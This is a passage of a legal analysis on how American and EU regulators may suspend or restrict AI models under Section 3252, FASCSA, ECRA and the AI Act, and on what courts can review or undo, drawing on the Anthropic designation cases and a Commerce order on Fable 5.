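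In 2016, the D.C. Circuit allowed side benefits to count in a narrower setting. The Clean Air Act let the EPA choose between a strict limit on an acid gas from industrial boilers and a looser one based on a safe level of exposure. The EPA chose the strict limit partly because it would also cut other pollutants, and the court upheld the choice. The EPA already had to regulate the boilers, so the side benefit affected only which limit it chose. Cleaner air was also a purpose of the Act, which made it a much less surprising reason than, for example, winning a contract.

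The mercury dispute shows that the simple rule works less well when the trigger is vague. A precise trigger, such as an "imminent catastrophic risk", excludes collateral benefits, but a vague one may include them. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission act where "necessary and appropriate", which is nearly the phrase at issue in *Michigan*. A supporter of a withdrawal could therefore argue that protecting jobs helps make it "appropriate". FASCSA leaves less room for that argument, because the Secretary must find an exclusion necessary to protect national security "by reducing supply chain risk".

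### The aims of export control

Whether a benefit is collateral depends on the purposes for which Congress granted the power, and ECRA has unusually many. Its policy section, 50 U.S.C. § 4811, lists controlling weapons proliferation, terrorism, military programmes that pose a threat and the disruption of critical infrastructure. It also lists preserving American military superiority, strengthening the defence industrial base and carrying out foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy".

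The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) shows how far these aims can extend a government power. Commerce keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that generally may not receive American exports. In 2020 it added Changji Esquel, a company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, for using forced labour by Uyghurs and other minorities. The company denied this and argued that Commerce could not list anyone over human rights, because the provision requiring the list refers only to the first group of aims, on weapons, terrorism, military programmes and infrastructure.

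Judge Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion in Anthropic's case, rejected the argument. Another provision lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary to carry out" the statute, and listing a company for abusing human rights helps to carry it out because protecting those rights is one of its aims. The company's lawyers had weakened their position at the hearing by conceding that Commerce could probably create a separate list of human rights abusers. In 2023 the department added human rights to its criteria for the list, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Amends EAR to Explicitly Include Protection of Human Rights* (2023).

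The ruling supports a broad reading less strongly than it appears to. Congress exempted the listing from APA review, so Changji Esquel had to show that Commerce had violated a "clear and mandatory" limit. Katsas quoted an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". He therefore decided only that ECRA did not clearly forbid the listing. ECRA also explicitly mentions human rights, unlike most of the benefits a government might want from suspending an AI model.

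**Diplomatic credit** has the best claim to count, because carrying out foreign policy is itself an aim. If an ally's banks feared attacks by people using a model, Commerce could surely restrict it partly to reassure the ally. Restricting a model to gain leverage in negotiations is more doubtful. In May 2025 the department sent private letters restricting sales of chip-design software to China, and it lifted the restrictions in July after the two governments agreed on trade terms. One could call that foreign policy, but if every concession in a trade negotiation qualifies, the aim hardly limits the department's power. No court has ruled on the point.

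**Advantage for American companies.** Section 4811 also says that national security requires American leadership in science and technology, and that officials should avoid controls that damage it. Lutnick mentioned strengthening American leadership when he lifted the June order. That aim fits the statute well as a reason to restore an American model, but it is a poor reason to suspend one. Because it concerns the country's industry in general, it doesn't support an order that helps one American developer at the expense of another.

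**Revenue.** ECRA forbids charging a fee for a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In August 2025 President Trump nevertheless said that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for licences. A company that wants its licence has little reason to sue, so such a deal may escape court review even if it is unlawful. If Commerce had asked Anthropic for a share of Fable 5's foreign revenue before lifting the June order, the company would have had a strong commercial reason not to raise its legal objection, even though that objection would have been strong.

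Some delay is part of the purpose of a suspension. A regulator may keep a model offline while its developer repairs the weakness, as Anthropic did in June. Extending the order for six months to give the whole industry time to study AI safety would be a different decision. Slowing a foreign army's access to new models is a central aim of export control, but slowing American developers conflicts with the policy on AI leadership. A legislature that wants a general pause would do better to say so in a statute.

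### Eight benefits under four powers

Section 3252 and FASCSA leave the least room for collateral benefits, because the Secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. If removing Claude from weapons systems would deal with the risk, he cannot also remove it from a payroll office to protect the clerks' jobs. The requirement does not stop him from choosing a gentler measure that still deals with the risk, so he could give contractors 180 days instead of 30 because a rushed replacement would waste money. Proportionality limits the European Commission in a similar way.

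The AI Act also limits the Commission by assigning some aims to other powers. The Commission can use a fine to deter other providers, because fines must be "dissuasive", but Article 93 measures deal with a particular model and its provider's obligations. Protecting jobs is harder to classify, because the definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", which could cover job losses. A provider could reply that most job losses come from ordinary abilities that many models share, whereas a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

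In the table, "allowed" means that an official may count the benefit when choosing a response, once the statute's trigger is met, and "barred" means that she may not use it to justify a harsher measure. Courts have ruled on only a few of these combinations, so most entries are inferences from the statutes' wording. Under ECRA, even a measure based on a barred reason may stand, because little court review is available.

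| Benefit | Section 3252 | FASCSA | ECRA | AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage in a contract dispute | Barred: a contract position is not sabotage or subversion | Unsettled: a refused term can be evidence of risk, but the majority did not endorse pressure to sign | Barred: no connection with exports | Barred: the measure must enforce the Act |
| Warning to other firms | Barred: the California court treated a public example as punishment | Unsettled: deterrence might reduce supply chain risk, but the finding concerns one source | Unsettled: deterring careless exports fits the aims, but a licence letter is not a penalty | Barred: deterrence belongs to fines |
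| Advantage for a domestic or rival company | Barred: does not reduce the risk | Barred: does not reduce the risk | Unsettled: national leadership is an aim, but one company's gain is not | Barred: equal treatment of providers |
| Revenue | Barred: the power is to exclude, not to charge | Barred: the power is to exclude, not to charge | Barred: ban on licence fees and on export taxes | Barred: fines have their own procedure |
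| Time for safety research | Allowed if the research concerns the risk found | Allowed if the research concerns the risk found | Allowed if the research concerns the danger behind the control | Allowed if the research concerns the model's systemic risk |
| Slower race | Barred: the power concerns particular sources | Barred: the power concerns particular sources | Unsettled: slowing foreign militaries is an aim, but slowing American firms conflicts with another | Unsettled: "appropriate" is broad, but the measure concerns one provider's duties |
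| Protected jobs | Barred: does not reduce the risk | Barred: does not reduce the risk | Unsettled: defence industry jobs may fit an aim, but other jobs do not | Unsettled: "society as a whole" is broad, but the risk must come from advanced capabilities |
| Diplomatic credit | Barred: does not reduce the risk | Barred: does not reduce the risk | Allowed: foreign policy is an aim, though its limits are untested | Barred: the measure must enforce the Act |

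## What courts can review and what they can undo

A rule against suspending a model to raise revenue or win a contract dispute protects a developer only if a court can enforce it before the developer's customers have moved elsewhere. In the United States, whether a court can act in time depends heavily on which statute the official cites, because Section 3252, FASCSA and ECRA each lead to a different kind of review.

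### Three routes to court

Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in California under the APA. A company normally has six years to bring an APA claim and can combine it with constitutional claims against every agency that acted. The judge can examine the agency's record, hear evidence about the harm and block the designation while the case continues.

Section 3252 lets the Secretary limit disclosure of his reasons, and if he does, nobody may seek review "in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office or in any Federal court". Courts could read this as barring only bid protests, in which a company contests a contract award, or as barring every lawsuit. The clause did not stop Judge Lin from deciding Anthropic's case, but a future Secretary might rely on it.

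Under FASCSA's review provision, 41 U.S.C. § 1327, a company has 60 days after it receives notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review the action. Judge Lin could therefore cancel the Section 3252 designation but not the FASCSA one. The D.C. Circuit holds no trial and reviews the action on a record that the government files.

The D.C. Circuit was at first unsure whether it had anything to review. Section 1327 covers "covered procurement actions", such as barring a company from a contract, and Hegseth had arguably only authorised his department to take them. In April the court told both sides to address whether he had taken any specific action. The court decided the merits in September, so this question did not defeat Anthropic's case.

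The government also suggested that Section 1327 gives the court no power to suspend an exclusion while it hears a challenge. The judges refused a suspension for other reasons and did not decide the question. If the government is right, an unlawful exclusion could stay in force until the court's final ruling, which took almost seven months in Anthropic's case even on an accelerated schedule.

ECRA offers much less. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, the APA's provisions on public comment and judicial review do not apply to functions exercised under ECRA. Congress has exempted export controls in some form since 1949. ECRA makes an exception for civil penalties, which require notice and a hearing. A developer could in theory get that hearing by ignoring a letter like Lutnick's and waiting for a fine, but a wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Even a criminal trial might not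 allow a full challenge, because the Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Mandel* (1990) that defendants could not contest the Commerce Secretary's decision to control an item.

A company can also apply for a licence and appeal a refusal within the department. The appeal goes to the under secretary who heads the export control bureau, so the bureau in effect reviews its own decision.

### The claims that survive ECRA's exemption

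Section 4821 does not mention the Constitution, and courts require very clear language before concluding that Congress has barred constitutional claims. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), where a CIA employee said the agency had dismissed him because he was gay. The statute left dismissals to the director's judgment, so the employee could not challenge his dismissal under the APA, but a court could still hear his constitutional claims. A developer could likewise claim that Commerce restricted its model to punish its speech. A claim about lack of notice would be harder, because the developer must first show that the government took away something the Constitution protects, and courts have rarely recognised a right to export.

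A developer can also claim that the department acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its powers, by treating a conversation with Fable 5 as an export. But the Supreme Court made clear in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that such claims can achieve little.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. Texas and a local landowner argued that no statute allowed the commission to license private storage away from a reactor. Congress had let only a "party" to the licensing proceeding seek review, and neither was a party, so they tried to get around the restriction by calling the licence ultra vires. The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an ultra vires claim succeeds only if an agency has acted entirely outside its delegated powers and contrary to a specific prohibition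 in a statute. He considered the challengers' claim an ordinary argument about what the statute authorised.

The best argument against the June letter, that "export" does not cover a hosted model, has the same weakness. A judge hearing an APA case could accept it and set the order aside. In an ultra vires case, the judge would also have to find that Lutnick had violated a specific prohibition, and ECRA has no provision forbidding controls on remote access. ECRA's ban on licence fees is much closer to what the Court requires, so a developer would have a stronger ultra vires case against a demand for a share of its revenue than against the restriction itself.

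Kavanaugh added that ultra vires review is unavailable if a statutory scheme rules out all other forms of review. The government could argue that Section 4821 does this. The section is probably better read as removing only APA review, since the D.C. Circuit considered an ultra vires claim under ECRA in *Changji Esquel*, though that was three years before the Texas ruling.

Such claims occasionally succeed. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the D.C. Circuit ruled for an exporter because a Commerce official had reversed a hearing judge's decision when the statute let him only affirm, modify or vacate it. That violation was clear from the statute's text, but disputes about whether a model is dangerous, or whether a filter would have been enough, will seldom be so simple.

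### Secret evidence and the written record

In an APA case, the record is the material the agency had when it decided. In ECRA cases, the government has no general duty to file a record, which makes it very hard for a developer to show that officials ignored alternatives or gave a false reason.

A company can use the written record to defeat a security designation without any secrets being disclosed. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviewed the listing of WuXi, a Chinese drug-services company, as a "Chinese military company". The department had published one sentence of explanation. An internal report, which WuXi first saw during the lawsuit, relied on a state-owned group's 5.32% stake and on studies the company or its subsidiary had conducted with Chinese institutions. Boasberg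 concluded that the report probably misdescribed its sources on each of its three grounds. He accepted that the department deserved deference on security, but wrote that deference "cannot supply a connection between evidence and conclusion" that was missing from the report.

The date of a document can also matter. On March 4 the press published an internal memo in which Amodei accused the Department of War of lying. Government lawyers later cited it as evidence of hostility, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that officials knew of it when Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. In April the D.C. Circuit cited the accusation as a sign of how far the relationship had deteriorated. The judges were considering what would happen if they suspended the exclusion, so events after Hegseth's decision were relevant.

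In security cases, American courts generally let the government show classified evidence to the judges alone, as FASCSA does. But in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that due process could require an unclassified summary or access for a lawyer with a security clearance. That would help an AI developer considerably. If officials tell a judge in private that a secret technique makes a model write attack code, the judge cannot easily tell whether older models would produce the same code. The developer could test this within hours if it knew the technique.

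British courts can hold closed hearings where a security-cleared "special advocate" represents the excluded party's interests but usually cannot discuss the evidence with that party. When Bank Mellat challenged the Treasury's order, the UK Supreme Court agreed to read a secret judgment in the case, then said the document had not affected its reasoning.

EU courts put more pressure on the authority to share its evidence. The EU had ordered the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, frozen over suspected links to al-Qaeda. In its second judgment on his case, in 2013, the Court of Justice held that if the authorities will not give the court their evidence, the judges must decide on the material they have. A Commission decision to withdraw a model could therefore fail for lack of proof if it relied on a hacking test the Commission would not show the court, though the court can take steps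 to protect secrets it does receive.

### Blocking an order while the case continues

A developer usually needs a court to act long before the final judgment. Before granting early relief, American courts consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how the harms to each side compare, and whether relief would serve the public interest.

In April the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request on the balance of harms alone. It accepted that the company's losses were legally irreparable, because Anthropic could not recover the money if it won, but it treated the harm as mainly financial. The judges found that Anthropic had not shown that the designation had silenced it, and they noted some evidence that the publicity had helped, including Amodei's remark that Claude was second in the app store rankings. Against Anthropic's harm, they weighed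 the burden of making the military "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during a war.

This seems to overstate what a suspension would have required, since the department could still have declined to buy Claude. Boasberg made this point in the WuXi case, where the department wanted a substantial bond in case the injunction forced it to spend money on unwanted services. He set the bond at $1, saying the department was confusing permission with compulsion. The April order is better justified for contractors. Without the exclusion, the department would have had to use other powers to keep Claude out of its contractors' and subcontractors' work while the war continued.

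Boasberg also rejected the argument that WuXi's losses were too small relative to its $6.7 billion annual revenue. Customers were already moving drug projects to competitors, and a customer that has spent months qualifying a new supplier is unlikely to return. An AI developer could make a similar argument about a hospital that has rebuilt its software around another model. But it would need evidence that the hospital is unlikely to return, because switching models is often much easier than moving the manufacture of a drug.

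Another Chinese company won relief in *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021). The department had put the phone maker on an earlier list of Chinese military companies on January 14, 2021, and a ban on Americans buying its shares was due to begin in mid-March. The department's evidence included the company's investment in 5G and AI and an award to its founder that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had also received. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing on March 12, days before the ban. He doubted that weighty security interests were at stake, partly because the department had left the power unused for almost 20 years. In May the department agreed to remove the company from the list.

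In these cases, Contreras and Boasberg thought the companies would probably win, whereas the D.C. Circuit did not consider the merits of Anthropic's FASCSA case in April. That matters because a court that looks only at the balance of harms will nearly always find that harm to a war effort outweighs a company's lost revenue.

### Vacatur, remand and injunction

A court that finds a decision unlawful can cancel it, which American lawyers call vacatur. It can send the decision back to the agency, which they call remand, sometimes leaving it in force. It can also issue an injunction, an order that forbids officials to do something.

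*Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), a D.C. Circuit opinion by Judge Bradley Garcia, shows how little a company can gain from winning. The department listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors, in January 2024. That October it cancelled the listing and immediately relisted the company on additional grounds, without first letting Hesai see or answer the new unclassified evidence.

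Garcia held that the listing affected a legally protected interest because it damaged Hesai's reputation and automatically barred it from some government contracts and funding. Hesai did not have to name a contract it had lost. The Constitution therefore required the department to show Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the decision became final. Garcia rejected the argument that national security alone justified delaying these steps. Garcia also rejected the claim that a warning would have let Hesai hide its ties to the Chinese government, because the company was publicly traded and already knew the department was watching it. Hesai did not have to prove that its response would have changed the result.

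After more than two years of litigation, Hesai had a right to answer the evidence, but the court left the 2024 listing in place while the department corrected its procedure. The court had done the same in two earlier cases about terrorist designations because of the security interests involved. The department had also listed Hesai again in June 2026, so cancelling the older listing would have had less effect.

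The government asked Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for the same treatment. She refused because she had ruled against the Section 3252 designation on substance as well as procedure. A judge considering vacatur weighs how serious the errors are against the disruption vacatur would cause. The government could not point to any harm from five months under a preliminary injunction. Lin therefore vacated the designation.

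Lin added a permanent injunction because vacatur alone would not stop agencies from carrying out the President's directive again. The government objected that a court cannot issue a declaratory judgment against the President, but he was not a defendant and the order bound the agencies. The order left them free to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully. Lin also refused a seven-day delay of the injunction.

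Whether a court overturns an order for a substantive or a procedural error will probably matter a great deal to AI developers. If a regulator's only mistake was failing to give notice, it can give notice, hear the developer and reissue the order. A ruling that the model does not meet the statute's definition is much harder to avoid, although the regulator could try to act under another statute.

| Order | Court action | Time after the order | Effect |
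|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's listing, January 2021 | Preliminary injunction | 57 days | Department later removed the company |
| Hesai's second listing, October 2024 | D.C. Circuit found a due process violation | 22 months | Listing stayed in force |
| Anthropic's Section 3252 designation, March 2026 | Preliminary injunction | 23 days | Court later vacated the designation |
| Anthropic's FASCSA designation, March 2026 | Suspension refused | 36 days | Designation stayed in force, and the court upheld it in September |
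| Fable 5 letter, June 2026 | Apparently no ruling | Not applicable | Commerce lifted the order after 18 days |
| WuXi's listing, June 2026 | Preliminary injunction | 60 days | Listing blocked during the case |

### The Fable 5 order

Legion LegalTech sued over the June letter on June 23, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Commerce lifted the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful.

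Even a fast ruling might have come too late. Judge Lin issued her first injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued in March. If Anthropic had sued over the June letter on Monday, June 15, a ruling at the same speed would have come on July 2, two days after the order ended. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two, but few would do so on an ultra vires theory when the government claims a security threat.

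The end of an order can also end the lawsuit, because American courts do not decide disputes that no longer matter to the parties. A case can continue if the government stopped voluntarily and might do the same thing again, or if the problem recurs but never lasts long enough for a court to decide it. Hesai's appeal continued after a new listing partly because the department had not shown that it would give notice in the future. Legion would have a harder argument because Commerce withdrew the letter altogether. It could point out that Commerce can still use the legal theory behind the letter, but it would have to show that it was reasonably likely to lose access to a model that way again.

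Sovereign immunity also blocks most claims for money against the federal government. A business that lost customers during those 18 days could therefore be right about the law and still receive neither a ruling nor compensation.

### Interim relief in the EU courts

A developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court's president normally decides requests for suspension and in urgent cases can act before hearing the Commission. The developer must present a plausible case, show that it will suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and persuade the president that its interests outweigh the public's.

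Many companies fail to meet the second requirement. The EU can owe compensation for unlawful acts, so its courts usually treat financial loss as repairable unless it threatens the company's survival or would permanently change its market position. They take the resources of the whole corporate group into account. American courts often treat the same kind of loss as irreparable because sovereign immunity prevents companies from recovering it. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would therefore find it easier to prove irreparable harm in American courts than in EU courts. The EU approach is rather generous to the Commission, since in practice companies must prove a sufficiently serious breach of EU law to win compensation.

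ByteDance failed to win interim relief from its designation under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on the largest platforms. The president of the General Court found in February 2024 that ByteDance had not shown urgency, and the court dismissed the case that July. The judgment came eight months after the application, which is fast for such a case but long relative to the life of an AI model.

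Amazon at first won a suspension of its duty under the Digital Services Act to publish details of the advertisements on its site. The president granted it in September 2023 because published information cannot be made secret again. The Court of Justice reversed this in March 2024, accepting that Amazon might suffer irreparable harm but giving more weight to the public interest in applying the law without years of delay. A developer resisting an order to hand over model weights could use Amazon's argument about secrecy, and might do better than Amazon because the weights would stay confidential only if the inspectors' security held. It would have more difficulty getting a court to suspend an order withdrawing a model to prevent a cyberattack. In 1999 the president refused to suspend a ban on an antibiotic that Pfizer sold for use in animal feed, holding that public health outweighed the company's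 losses.

The EU courts can also leave an unlawful measure in force for a time. In the first Kadi judgment, in 2008, the Court of Justice annulled the freeze on Kadi's assets because it violated his procedural and property rights. The court kept the freeze in effect for up to three months so that the authorities could correct the violations, whereas the remand in Hesai had no deadline.

### Whether weak review is a flaw or a choice

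Defenders of ECRA's exemption can argue that Congress kept it deliberately, since export controls had been exempt for almost 70 years when Congress passed the modern law in 2018. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld a similar exemption in an earlier export statute, partly because export decisions involve foreign policy and lawsuits could delay them or expose sensitive information. The court noted that plaintiffs could still bring constitutional claims and claims that the government had exceeded its authority. Congress can also supervise the department directly, as the House members tried to do in June. And Anthropic recovered its models through negotiation faster than it probably could have through litigation.

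These are good reasons for limiting review of a chip shipment to a foreign buyer, but they apply much less well to an order that also cut off American businesses with nothing to export. FASCSA also undermines the claim that secrecy and speed require so little review. Congress passed it in the same year as ECRA but let a court review exclusions even when the evidence is classified. The contrast does show that Congress made a deliberate choice about exports, but it is little evidence that Congress expected "export" to cover a conversation with a hosted model.

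A challenger could go further and argue that Section 4821 protects only functions that officials exercise under ECRA, so an order about something other than an export falls outside the exemption. But almost any legal error could be described this way, which would leave the exemption with very little effect. Courts have avoided that result by requiring a clear violation.

A negotiating developer with no realistic prospect of a court ruling may accept conditions that officials could not lawfully impose. Congress could reduce the pressure to accept them and still protect secrets by adding a review provision like Section 1327 to ECRA for orders that restrict access inside the United States. The provision would also need to specify whether the court can suspend an order during the case, which is unclear under Section 1327.
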